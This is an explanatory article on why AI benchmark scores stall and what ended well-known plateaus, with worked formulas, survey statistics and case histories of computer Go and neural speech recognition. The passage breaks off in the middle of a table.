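# Plateaus in AI benchmarks and what ended them

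## What a benchmark plateau is and what can end one

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, mathematics problems to solve or games to play. The state of the art at any date is the best score reported by then, so over time it can only rise or stay level. On some benchmarks it has stayed almost level for years, even though far higher scores were possible. Such a period is called a plateau, or stall.

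Several well-known plateaus ended in rapid improvement, including those of programs that play the board game Go and systems that solve the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. How useful these cases are for forecasting depends on what ended the plateaus. If more computing power was enough, then more money and time should end most plateaus, but if each required a new idea, nobody can predict when the next idea will come. The same question arises when AI systems carry out AI research themselves, since they can get stuck too.

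### Training, use and scoring

Most of the systems in these cases are neural networks, which are programs that pass an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. What a network does depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large network has billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. When the network is in use, the weights normally stay fixed. Developers can devote computing power to either phase. Test-time computation is the computation a system does while solving a problem, for example to write out a long chain of reasoning.

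Training often starts with pretraining on a large, general body of data. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Reinforcement learning may follow. This is training by trial and error, in which the algorithm makes behaviour that earned a reward more likely. If the system never earns a reward, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

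Search means generating many candidate moves, programs or proofs and keeping those that score well. It works best with a verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is correct. If a system solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a verifier can pick out a success, a hundred independent attempts will solve the problem 63% of the time without any change to the system's weights.

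The realistic range of scores on a benchmark is often narrower than 0% to 100%. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that random guessing between two equally common categories already scores 50%, and that mislabelled test items can put 100% out of reach of even the best conceivable system. A record stuck at 97% may therefore have no room to improve, while one stuck at 52% on such a two-way test is barely better than guessing.

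### Why a curve goes flat

A flat curve can mean that the technique has stopped improving, that hardly anyone is trying to raise scores, that scores have reached the ceiling, or that systems are getting better in a way the scoring rule doesn't measure. The curve looks the same in all four cases, but only the first calls for a breakthrough.

Plateaus can also result from lack of effort rather than a technical barrier, and this is probably common. Of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected, only 1,935 had results from three or more different dates. The rest have too few dates to show much of a trend. A long gap between records on a neglected benchmark is weak evidence that the task is hard, so the informative plateaus are those where capable groups kept submitting results without beating the record.

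A benchmark can hide progress when a system passes a task only by getting every step right. If a task has ten steps and the system gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1%. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the task 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or about 35%.

| Reliability per step | Success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
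| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a task requires ten correct steps, a system whose reliability on each step rises by ten points a year could look stuck for the first two years and much better by the fourth. A small test can hide the early progress completely. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, a system with 50% reliability per step scores zero about 91% of the time, and one with 60% reliability still does so about 55% of the time. A leaderboard would probably show no difference between them.

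The calculation assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability whatever happened before, and that the system never repairs a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions and uses them to derive the length of task that a system can finish with probability *s* when its reliability per step is *p*, which is roughly ln *s* / ln *p*. For even odds of success, that is 7 steps at 90% reliability, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. So a benchmark can also understate progress. If scores on single-step questions creep from 99% to 99.9%, the benchmark seems to have stalled, but the systems can now finish tasks ten times as long.

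Real systems follow the formula only loosely. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) tested a model that operates apps through their user interface. On tasks of five and six steps, the model got 64–71% of individual steps right, but it completed 21.3% of the five-step tasks and 7.6% of the six-step tasks. The formula predicts 11–18% and 7–13% respectively, which is close to the measured rates but a smaller drop. Newer systems also do worse on longer tasks. On the simulated phone tasks of *APPSim-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded on 43.6% of the shortest tasks and 14.1% of the longest.

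There is also direct evidence that reliability is not constant from step to step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a number for each word in a list and had them keep a running total as the words came up, one per turn. Models that made almost no errors on the first turn grew less accurate later, partly because their own earlier mistakes in the record made new ones more likely. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four preregistered experiments on two models and compared the same opening steps inside a shorter and a longer task. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer task every time, and the largest single cause was longer lists in the instructions. The ten-step example therefore gets the shape of the effect right, but it is not a sound way to convert a whole-task score into a reliability per step.

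In 2023, researchers disagreed about the role of all-or-nothing scoring in reports of "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, scored the same GPT-3 family answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Accuracy jumped with model size when every digit had to be right, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong characters. By adding more test problems, they also found that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, were right more often than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

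A finer score does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during pretraining on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. The sharp turn remained when accuracy was replaced with two graded measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct option. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, repeating the training hundreds of times from different random starting points. The runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, and the gap persisted under a graded error measure. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with network size. These experiments concern model size and training, not calendar years, but the same lesson applies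 to plateaus over time. When a benchmark curve is flat, a finer score is the first thing to check, but sometimes it will be flat too.

Benchmarks without countable steps can hide progress too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α the steepness of the curve, and σ the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a model four units below the difficulty scores 1.8%, and a one-unit gain in capability adds only three percentage points, compared with 24 in the middle of the curve. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much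 better. They chose an S-shaped curve because past scores roughly follow one, and they treat capability as a single number, though they say it is not. The formula therefore shows how steady progress could produce a plateau and then a burst, but not that any particular plateau came about that way.

### How common the pattern is

Ott and colleagues' count of benchmark histories is still the broadest. It covers computer vision and language processing results from 2008 to mid-2021, taken from Papers With Code, a public website that gathered scores from research papers. The count is now a historical record, as the site shut down in July 2025, according to the online-course company Coursera. A revived version started in May 2026 with about 3,000 results, according to its developer at the AI company Hugging Face (Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*).

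The comparison of shapes included only score curves with at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, since one benchmark can have several scoring rules. A clustering algorithm sorted the curves into three groups. The largest, with 460 curves, resembled continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then flattened near their best values. The remaining 241, or 22%, looked like a stall followed by a burst.

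They also defined a measure of how much each new record contributed. The relative improvement of result *i* is

r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

where R_i is the new score, R_{i−1} the previous record, A the first score in the series and M the last. Take invented scores of 20, 22, 23 and 60. The whole range is 60 − 20 = 40, so the steps come to 2/40 = 0.05, 1/40 = 0.025 and 37/40 = 0.925. A single result supplied over nine tenths of all the progress, which is what a burst looks like in this measure. But scores of 20, 20.2, 20.3 and 24 give exactly the same three values. The measure leaves out the ceiling and the time between results, and each value shrinks if a later record raises M.

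The 22% figure needs similar care. A stall of some months could qualify, whereas the plateaus of interest here lasted years. The algorithm also put every curve into one of three groups, even if it fitted none of them well. From a sample of the literature, Ott and colleagues estimated that the website held only about a third of the record-setting results, and missing records can make a gradual climb look like a jump. The census does show that late bursts are not unusual in benchmark histories, but Ott and colleagues found no clear pattern that would have let anyone predict one.

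In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined whether 60 text benchmarks for language models could still tell the best models apart, which is different from measuring a plateau, despite the paper's title. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get R. They then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with smaller test sets tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

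Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the state in which the leading models' scores are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. However, they had to use the best score so far as the ceiling, so their saturation index can be high even when scores are low. On a test of 400 questions, leading models at 90% and 88% get an index of about 0.96, and leading models at 32% and 30% get about 0.98. The researchers call a cluster of low scores stagnation, say that a new kind of model may break it up, and leave distinguishing saturation from temporary plateaus to future work.

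The index also describes a single moment, while a plateau lasts years. A benchmark can be on a plateau even when its top systems are far apart, for example if the best has held the record at 40% for four years while its rivals score 20%. Even when scores stop rising at a low level, the cause can be a flaw in the benchmark. Their paper cites the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models can't make progress on such a task until someone fixes the test.

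### Other technologies, and the plateaus that never ended

Progress also stalls in technologies other than AI. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven series of performance records, including bridge spans, land speed and the temperatures at which materials superconduct. The series contain 18 plateaus of 5 to 53 years, averaging 21, and the periods of progress between them averaged 20 years. For example, the brightest artificial light became ten orders of magnitude brighter in the 16 years up to 1976, largely because of the laser, and then did not improve for 19 years.

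AI Impacts looked for visible changes in the charts and did no statistical analysis, so another reader might choose different boundaries. It describes two of the 18 periods as times when particle accelerators kept improving, but more slowly. The causes it suggests only partly overlap with those that matter for benchmarks. It suggests that some technologies met a physical limit or exhausted a basic design. Others stalled because fuel became cheap or a war moved engineers to different work, leaving few people trying to improve them, as can also happen with benchmarks.

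In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) modelled 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, printers and car batteries, as a series of steps with flat waits between them. The average wait ranged from 1.25 years for magnetic computer memory to 19.7 years for incandescent lamps. They counted any improvement in a product on sale as a step, however small, so these waits are not plateaus as AI Impacts defines them. In forecasts of the last five years of data, made without extra information about each market, assuming no change gave a median error of 0.24, much lower than the 0.45 for a smooth exponential curve and slightly higher than the 0.20 for the step-and-wait model.

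None of these figures measures the chance that a stall will end. Suppose a hundred tasks stall and twenty of them break through within ten years. A list of famous breakthroughs would then show twenty plateaus, all of which ended. The list would be the same if those twenty had come from thirty stalled tasks, or from a thousand. The average plateau on the list would also be too short, because the longest stalls haven't ended and so aren't included.

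The wider surveys reduce this selection problem without removing it. AI Impacts includes plateaus that were still going when its data stopped, such as the record for the highest altitude a person has reached, unbroken since 1970, but it can only record their length up to that point. The census by Ott and colleagues placed a curve in the group of 241 only if its burst came before mid-2021, so some of the 378 flattened curves may have taken off since. Case histories of plateaus that ended are good evidence of how a stall can end but nearly worthless for estimating how often stalls end.

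### Telling the causes apart

Four kinds of change could end a plateau. The first is scale, which means using more computation, and usually a larger model, with the same method. The second is a new method, such as a different network design or way of training. The third is new data, either collected by people or generated by a program (synthetic data). The fourth is a change in the test setup, including the harness, which is the software that controls a model's inputs, memory, tools and number of attempts. A harness that allows more tools or attempts can raise a score without any change to the model.

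A record-breaking system tends to differ from its predecessor in several of these at once. Researchers separate their effects by ablation, in which they remove or change one ingredient, keep the rest fixed and measure how the score changes. In a small example, Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion weights, reset its final layers to random values and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% questions, most of the 80 copies scored near zero because they did not produce a valid choice of answer. With 10%, some copies got past this problem and others did not. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above the level of guessing. When the researchers kept the share at 10% but used a model three times the size, all its copies got past the problem too. Either more questions or a larger model was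 enough, but the problem was an easy one, since the models mainly had to relearn the answer format.

In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, but they still tended to make more mistakes after earlier ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this tendency. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not manage four steps in one go, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. R1 had both different training and more test-time computation, so this comparison does not separate their effects.

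Ablations can't always divide the credit for an improvement into percentages. For example, an old system might score 20, rising to 22 with new data alone, 23 with more computation alone, and 60 with both. Removing the new data from the finished system would lower its score by 37 points, and removing the extra computation would lower it by 38. These losses add up to 75 points, although the whole improvement was only 40. Each ingredient looks like the one that ended the plateau, but a team that tried only one of them would have made almost no progress.

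## Go: search that could use more computing power, then learned judgement

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to the group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. For decades, Go was the best-known board game that computers still played poorly.

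Progress in computer Go is measured by ranks and match results, since the game has no fixed set of test questions. Amateur ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan, while professionals have a separate dan scale. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. The handicap a program needed to beat a professional is therefore the most informative measure of progress over the years.

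### Why the chess recipe failed

A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, as far as time allows. It then uses a formula to score the position at the end of each sequence, and works backwards to the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. Alpha-beta pruning lets it skip sequences that can't affect the choice. IBM's Deep Blue used this approach to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

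A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 37 in chess, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012). Looking one move further ahead therefore multiplies the work by about 200. If processor speed doubles every two years, a program that examines every move can look one move deeper about every 15 years in Go and every 10 years in chess. Pruning shortens both intervals, but the one for Go is still much longer.

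The other obstacle was the formula for judging a position. Chess programs get a good first estimate by adding up the values of the pieces, since a queen is worth more than a pawn. Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may not become clear for a hundred moves. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* rates the best formulas of the time at beginner level.

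Evidence from smaller boards suggests that judging positions was the harder problem. Go on a 9 by 9 board has about as many legal moves per turn as chess. Yet the French programmer Rémi Coulom noted in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2007) that even on this board, chess techniques had failed to produce a program stronger than experienced human players. One reason he gave is that a chess program can stop its search at a quiet position, where no capture is pending, whereas most Go positions are still unsettled.

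Programmers tried to make up for this with hand-written knowledge. A typical program had several thousand patterns of stones, an opening book and special searches for capturing groups, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013). The paper also gives the results of the Ing Cup, whose winning program played young human players each year, often trainee professionals. A program first won with 17 extra stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997, but none had won with nine by the last cup in 2000. Programs improved by roughly a stone a year in the 1990s but were still very far from an even game.

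Progress was slow even though, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the sponsor offered over a million US dollars for a win without a handicap. From about 2000 to 2006, increasing processor power had little effect on Go programs, according to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* on computer-go.info, a site that collects games between people and computers. More speed let a program look slightly further ahead, but it still evaluated the positions it found with a beginner's judgement.

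### Monte Carlo tree search

The solution was for programs to play a position out to the end of the game instead of judging it unfinished. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, when the winner is easy to determine. It repeats this many times and uses the share of wins as its estimate of the position. These random games are called playouts, and methods that estimate by random sampling are called Monte Carlo methods. An early Monte Carlo program, Bernd Brügmann's Gobble, was much weaker than the programs built on hand-written knowledge, and Couëtoux and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a tree search.

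In 2006, Coulom presented a way to combine playouts with a growing tree of moves, and used it in his program Crazy Stone. Monte Carlo tree search, as the method is now known, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the stored tree. At each position it picks the move with the highest score under a selection rule, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. From there it plays random moves for both sides to the end of the game.
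3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every move on the path it took through the tree.
4. It adds one new position to the tree, the first one that the playout reached.

The selection rule has to divide playouts between moves that have done well and moves that the program has hardly tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári adapted one in 2006 from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler faces the same dilemma:

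score = w/n + c √(ln N / n)

n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those tries that ended in a win, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often, and the constant c sets its weight.

Suppose c is 1 and a position has two moves, one with 60 wins in 100 tries and the other with 5 in 10. N is then 110, and its natural logarithm is about 4.70. The first move scores 0.60 + √(4.70/100), or about 0.82. The second scores 0.50 + √(4.70/10), or about 1.19, so the program tries the second move next despite its lower win rate. If that move keeps winning half the time, the program returns to the first one after 38 more tries. With c below about 0.21, the program would have tried the first move next.

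When time runs out, the program needs a different criterion for choosing which move to play. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) compares a move that won 7 of 10 tries with one that won 65,000 of 100,000. The first has the higher win rate, but the second is the safer choice, so programs usually choose the move with the most wins or tries.

The formula is the best-known part of the method, but probably not the main reason it succeeded in Go. Couëtoux and colleagues consider it much less important than how a program chooses moves in its playouts and the Go knowledge that steers the tree towards plausible moves. In playouts, the strong programs favoured certain moves, such as those that saved a group from immediate capture, rather than playing purely at random.

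The new method ended the first stall, and the biggest change it brought was to make faster computers more useful. The random error in a win rate is at most about 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and half a point after 10,000. More playouts also make the tree deeper, so the random phase starts later in the game. With enough time, the search is certain to find the best move, although this may take far more time than anyone has. The work is also easy to split among processors. In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, the Go programmer Pascutto writes that the strength of a Go program now scaled with hardware for the first time.

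### From nine stones to four, and then a slowdown

The British Go Association's history lists most of the landmark games on the full board. Each row of the table shows a win against a professional.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo, on an 800-node supercomputer | 8-dan professional | 9 stones |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone, on an 8-core personal computer | 4-dan professional | 8 stones |
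| 2010 | MoGo and Many Faces of Go | Professionals | 7 stones |
| 2010–2011 | Zen | Professional | 6 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida | 4 stones |
| June 2013 | Zen | Top professional | 3 stones |

Programs also rose in rank on KGS, a server where people and programs play online. Zen reached 3 dan in 2010 and 6 dan in 2012.

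The handicap fell from nine stones to four in about four years. At that pace, these programs would have played professionals on even terms by about 2015, but they stopped well short of that. *Human vs. Computer Go* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that Zen, the strongest program until October 2015, could beat a top professional with four stones but lost with three. This conflicts with the three-stone win of June 2013, but only by one stone.

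It is harder to establish whether this was a real plateau, because one of the main measures of program strength was unavailable for several years. CGOS, a server that rated programs by their games against each other, was down from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita, 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). A flat line across those years on a chart of its ratings would only connect the last point before the gap to the first one after it. Handicap games against professionals are a poor substitute, because there were few of them, the hardware varied enormously, and it is unclear how seriously the professionals took them.

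Other evidence still points to a slowdown. In 2014, Crazy Stone lost an even match to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur, after winning the first game by 1.5 points. Zen played him in October 2015, also won the first game by 1.5 points, and lost the match 3–1. The highest KGS rank of both programs was still 6 dan. *Go-bot, Go*, published in July 2014 by developers of the Go program Fuego, also describes progress over the preceding few years as slower. The record supports a slowdown of about three years in which programs gained perhaps a stone, which is a much weaker case of a plateau than the one before 2006.

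In 2014, after Crazy Stone beat a professional with a four-stone head start, a journalist asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. He guessed "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions.

The playouts are a likely cause of the slowdown. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe judging positions this way as "frequently inaccurate", and cite Huang and Müller's 2013 study of the limits of tree search in Go. Suppose White threatens a large black group and Black can save it with only one of 200 possible replies. A competent player always finds that reply, so the group is safe. A random playout finds it once in 200 times, so the program rates the group as lost, and more playouts only make the wrong estimate more precise. The growing tree corrects the error once it includes the right reply,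 but if the fight is twenty moves away, the tree may never get that far.

### AlphaGo's two networks

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, five games to none without a handicap. It still used Monte Carlo tree search, but added two neural networks of a kind that had recently transformed image recognition. The networks treated the board as a 19 by 19 image.

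The policy network suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 28 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS, to predict which move the human player had made. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best published result from any other group. Programs had learned move patterns from expert games since 2007. Lee and colleagues recount that two teams, one of them from DeepMind, published the first deep networks for the task within ten days of each other in December 2014. The method that ended the slowdown was public about nine months after Coulom's forecast.

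The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were not enough to train it, because consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone but have the same winner, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 separate outcomes. When Silver and colleagues trained the network on these games, it memorised results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had a version of the policy network strengthened by reinforcement learning play more than 30 million games against itself, and took one position from each. With this synthetic data, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones.

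Adding both networks to the search required small changes to the steps above. The bonus in the selection rule became proportional to the probability that the policy network gave the move, so a move with a probability of 30% started with thirty times the bonus of one with 1%. At the edge of the tree, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. The policy network that imitated people worked better for setting the bonus than its stronger successor. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

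### Networks or hardware?

AlphaGo used far more hardware than its rivals. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that are well suited to neural networks. But Silver and colleagues also tested a version on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when that program started with four handicap stones.

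On the Elo scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank. Crazy Stone had 1,929 points and Zen 1,888. The single-machine AlphaGo had 2,890, almost the same as Fan Hui's 2,908, and the version on many machines had 3,140. The extra hardware added only 250 points, though this helped turn what might have been a close match against Fan Hui into a clear win. The single-machine version already led Crazy Stone by 961 points.

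The paper's ablations show what the networks contributed on that one machine. In versions without the policy network, the search used a simpler pattern-based predictor instead.

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Value network | 1,655 |
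| Policy network, without any search | 1,517 |
| Playouts | 1,457 |

With playouts alone, AlphaGo was weaker than Crazy Stone, whose playouts contained more hand-written Go knowledge, so a powerful machine without the networks would not have broken any record. Adding only the policy network gained 959 points, and adding only the value network gained 620. Adding both gained 1,433, slightly less than the two separate gains combined. Adding either network to the playouts would have taken AlphaGo past every earlier program.

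Computing power was still necessary, because the networks were slow. The policy network took about 3 milliseconds to process a position, while the predictor used in playouts took 2 microseconds. In tests with two seconds per move, AlphaGo's rating rose from 2,181 with one GPU to 2,738 with two, but further GPUs helped much less, raising it to 2,850 with four and 2,890 with eight.

Training AlphaGo's networks took about four weeks on 50 GPUs. Lee and colleagues estimated that a team with four GPUs would need a year to do the same, plus more than six years to generate the self-play positions. The six-year figure looks much too high because it is based on a hundred playouts per position. The AlphaGo paper describes one game per position, which would take about 24 days at the speed Lee and colleagues assumed. A small team would still have needed over a year for a single attempt.

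The ratings also help explain why Coulom's forecast was so far off. Crazy Stone was 979 points behind Fan Hui. Each time Silver and colleagues doubled the number of parallel searches in AlphaGo, up to 32, its rating rose by between 89 and 190 points. If Crazy Stone had gained as much whenever processors doubled in speed, it would have needed 5 to 11 doublings to catch up, or 10 to 22 years at one doubling every two years. This comparison between two different programs is rough, but it suggests that ten years was a reasonable guess for faster hardware alone. The win came after about a year and a half because of a method that no leading program yet used when he spoke.

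### Were human games essential?

An improved AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. It too had learned from human games. In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The program started with random moves and knew only the rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries.

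AlphaGo Zero uses a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and it uses no playouts. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the move it selects is usually better than the one the network would have chosen without search. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the search results and its evaluations match the eventual winner. The improved network makes later searches stronger, which then provide better training examples.

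After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none, running on 4 of Google's own AI chips while the older version used 48. Because so much else had changed, these results alone didn't show that human games were unnecessary, so Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained an identical network on the KGS games. That network was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in strength within a day.

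To measure the effect of the new network design separately, they also trained four networks on the same self-play games, one for each combination of old and new design features. Replacing the old layers with residual layers, a type from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points ahead of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. The better network design could therefore explain much of that lead, regardless of which games the program had learned from.

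The closest comparison to AlphaGo Zero is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method and type of network but started from human games. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games had not limited it to human level. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, but AlphaGo Master also kept playouts and hand-designed inputs, so the result can't show that human games did any harm.

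Human games were therefore not essential by 2017, but they had been a useful shortcut. Earlier programs that learned Go by self-play, such as NeuroGo and RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level. Learning without human games also took a great deal of computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 200 moves per game, playing them one after another would have taken more than 12 years.

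## Speech and object recognition: an old method with new data and hardware

AlphaGo used a type of neural network that had transformed image recognition in 2012, about a year after neural networks began to overtake older methods in speech recognition. In both fields, the winning method was decades old. Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights during training, became popular in the 1980s and soon allowed the computer scientist Yann LeCun to train networks that read handwriting, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Neural networks then took more than twenty years to become the best method for recognizing speech in telephone conversations and objects in photographs.

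### The flat years in speech recognition

The standard measure in speech recognition is the word error rate. It compares a system's transcript with a reference transcript by human listeners and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose the reference is "we used to go down to the lake every summer" and the system's output is "we used to go to the late every single summer". The output lacks "down", has "late" instead of "lake" and adds "single". That makes three errors in ten words, or 30%.

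The best-known test of conversational speech recognition uses Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. People on the phone hesitate and correct themselves, so their speech is harder to transcribe than text read aloud. The usual test set, from 2000, contains about two hours of Switchboard calls and a harder part called CallHome, with calls between friends and relatives.

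Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (May 2010) said that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and that funders had then withdrawn. A Coding Horror blog post, *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, puts the peak at 80% accuracy and adds that more data or computing power made no difference and that Carnegie Mellon researchers found the situation unchanged in 2006. The post cites Fortner, so it is not independent confirmation. The economics blog Econlib (2010) took Fortner's essay as a sign that "raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems". *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply in the trade magazine Speech Technology, called the essay poorly informed, mainly because Fortner had judged the technology by the standard of a film computer.

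Published error rates suggest slow progress rather than none. An accuracy of 80% means an error rate of roughly 20%. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) lists an elaborate system of the older type with an error rate of 17.1% on the Switchboard calls in the 2000 test. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) gives the error rate "just a few years ago" as 14%. If the 80% refers to comparable speech, which is uncertain, the error rate fell by three to six points in about a decade.

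A lack of effort may explain part of the slowdown. Fortner describes a loss of funding, and Saon and colleagues at IBM note that several test sets from 2002 to 2004 had gone unused for more than ten years. The published figures can't show how much faster the older method would have improved with steady funding.

### The part that the network replaced

A conventional speech recogniser cuts sound into short slices, called frames, and reduces each to a few dozen numbers that describe its frequencies. It represents a word as a series of speech sounds, and each sound as three successive states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. People pronounce a sound differently depending on its neighbours, so the system needs separate states for different contexts. The Switchboard system that Hinton and colleagues describe had 9,304 states.

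The recogniser then looks for the words that get the best combined score from three components:

- The acoustic model measures how well each frame fits each state. The older systems used Gaussian mixtures, which describe the typical sound of a state as a sum of bell curves, for example 40 per state.
- The hidden Markov model specifies which states can follow one another and how long each tends to last. This lets the system cope with fast and slow speech.
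- The language model estimates how likely a series of words is, typically from counts of three-word sequences in a large body of text.

The neural network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. It takes a frame with its neighbours as input and outputs a probability for every state. The hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule up to a constant factor:

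p(sound | state) ∝ p(state | sound) / p(state)

Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 2% and state B 4%, but A accounts for 0.1% of all frames in the training data and B for 1%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of frames gives a score of 0.02/0.001 = 20 for A and 0.04/0.01 = 4 for B, so A is the better fit. The rest of the pipeline stayed in place. The old system also labelled each frame of the new system's training data with its state.

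Researchers had tried this combination about two decades earlier, using networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. According to Hinton and colleagues, the hardware and training methods of the time couldn't handle many layers and large amounts of data, and networks with one hidden layer didn't outperform Gaussian mixtures by enough to replace them. The older method was also improving. In Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*, researcher Dong Yu explains that Gaussian mixtures overtook neural networks on large vocabularies after the invention of discriminative training, which trains a model specifically to tell right answers from wrong ones.

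Deep networks, which have several hidden layers, first succeeded in 2009 on a small speech test called TIMIT. The method that ended the stall had therefore already shown promise when Fortner's essay appeared. Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported a larger test in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. On telephone calls from a 2003 test, their seven-layer network reduced the error rate by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues break down the improvement. Every system in this table learned from the same 309 hours of speech, except the one in the last row, which had 2,000 hours.

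| Acoustic model | Weights (millions) | Error, 2000 test (Switchboard part) | Error, 2003 test |
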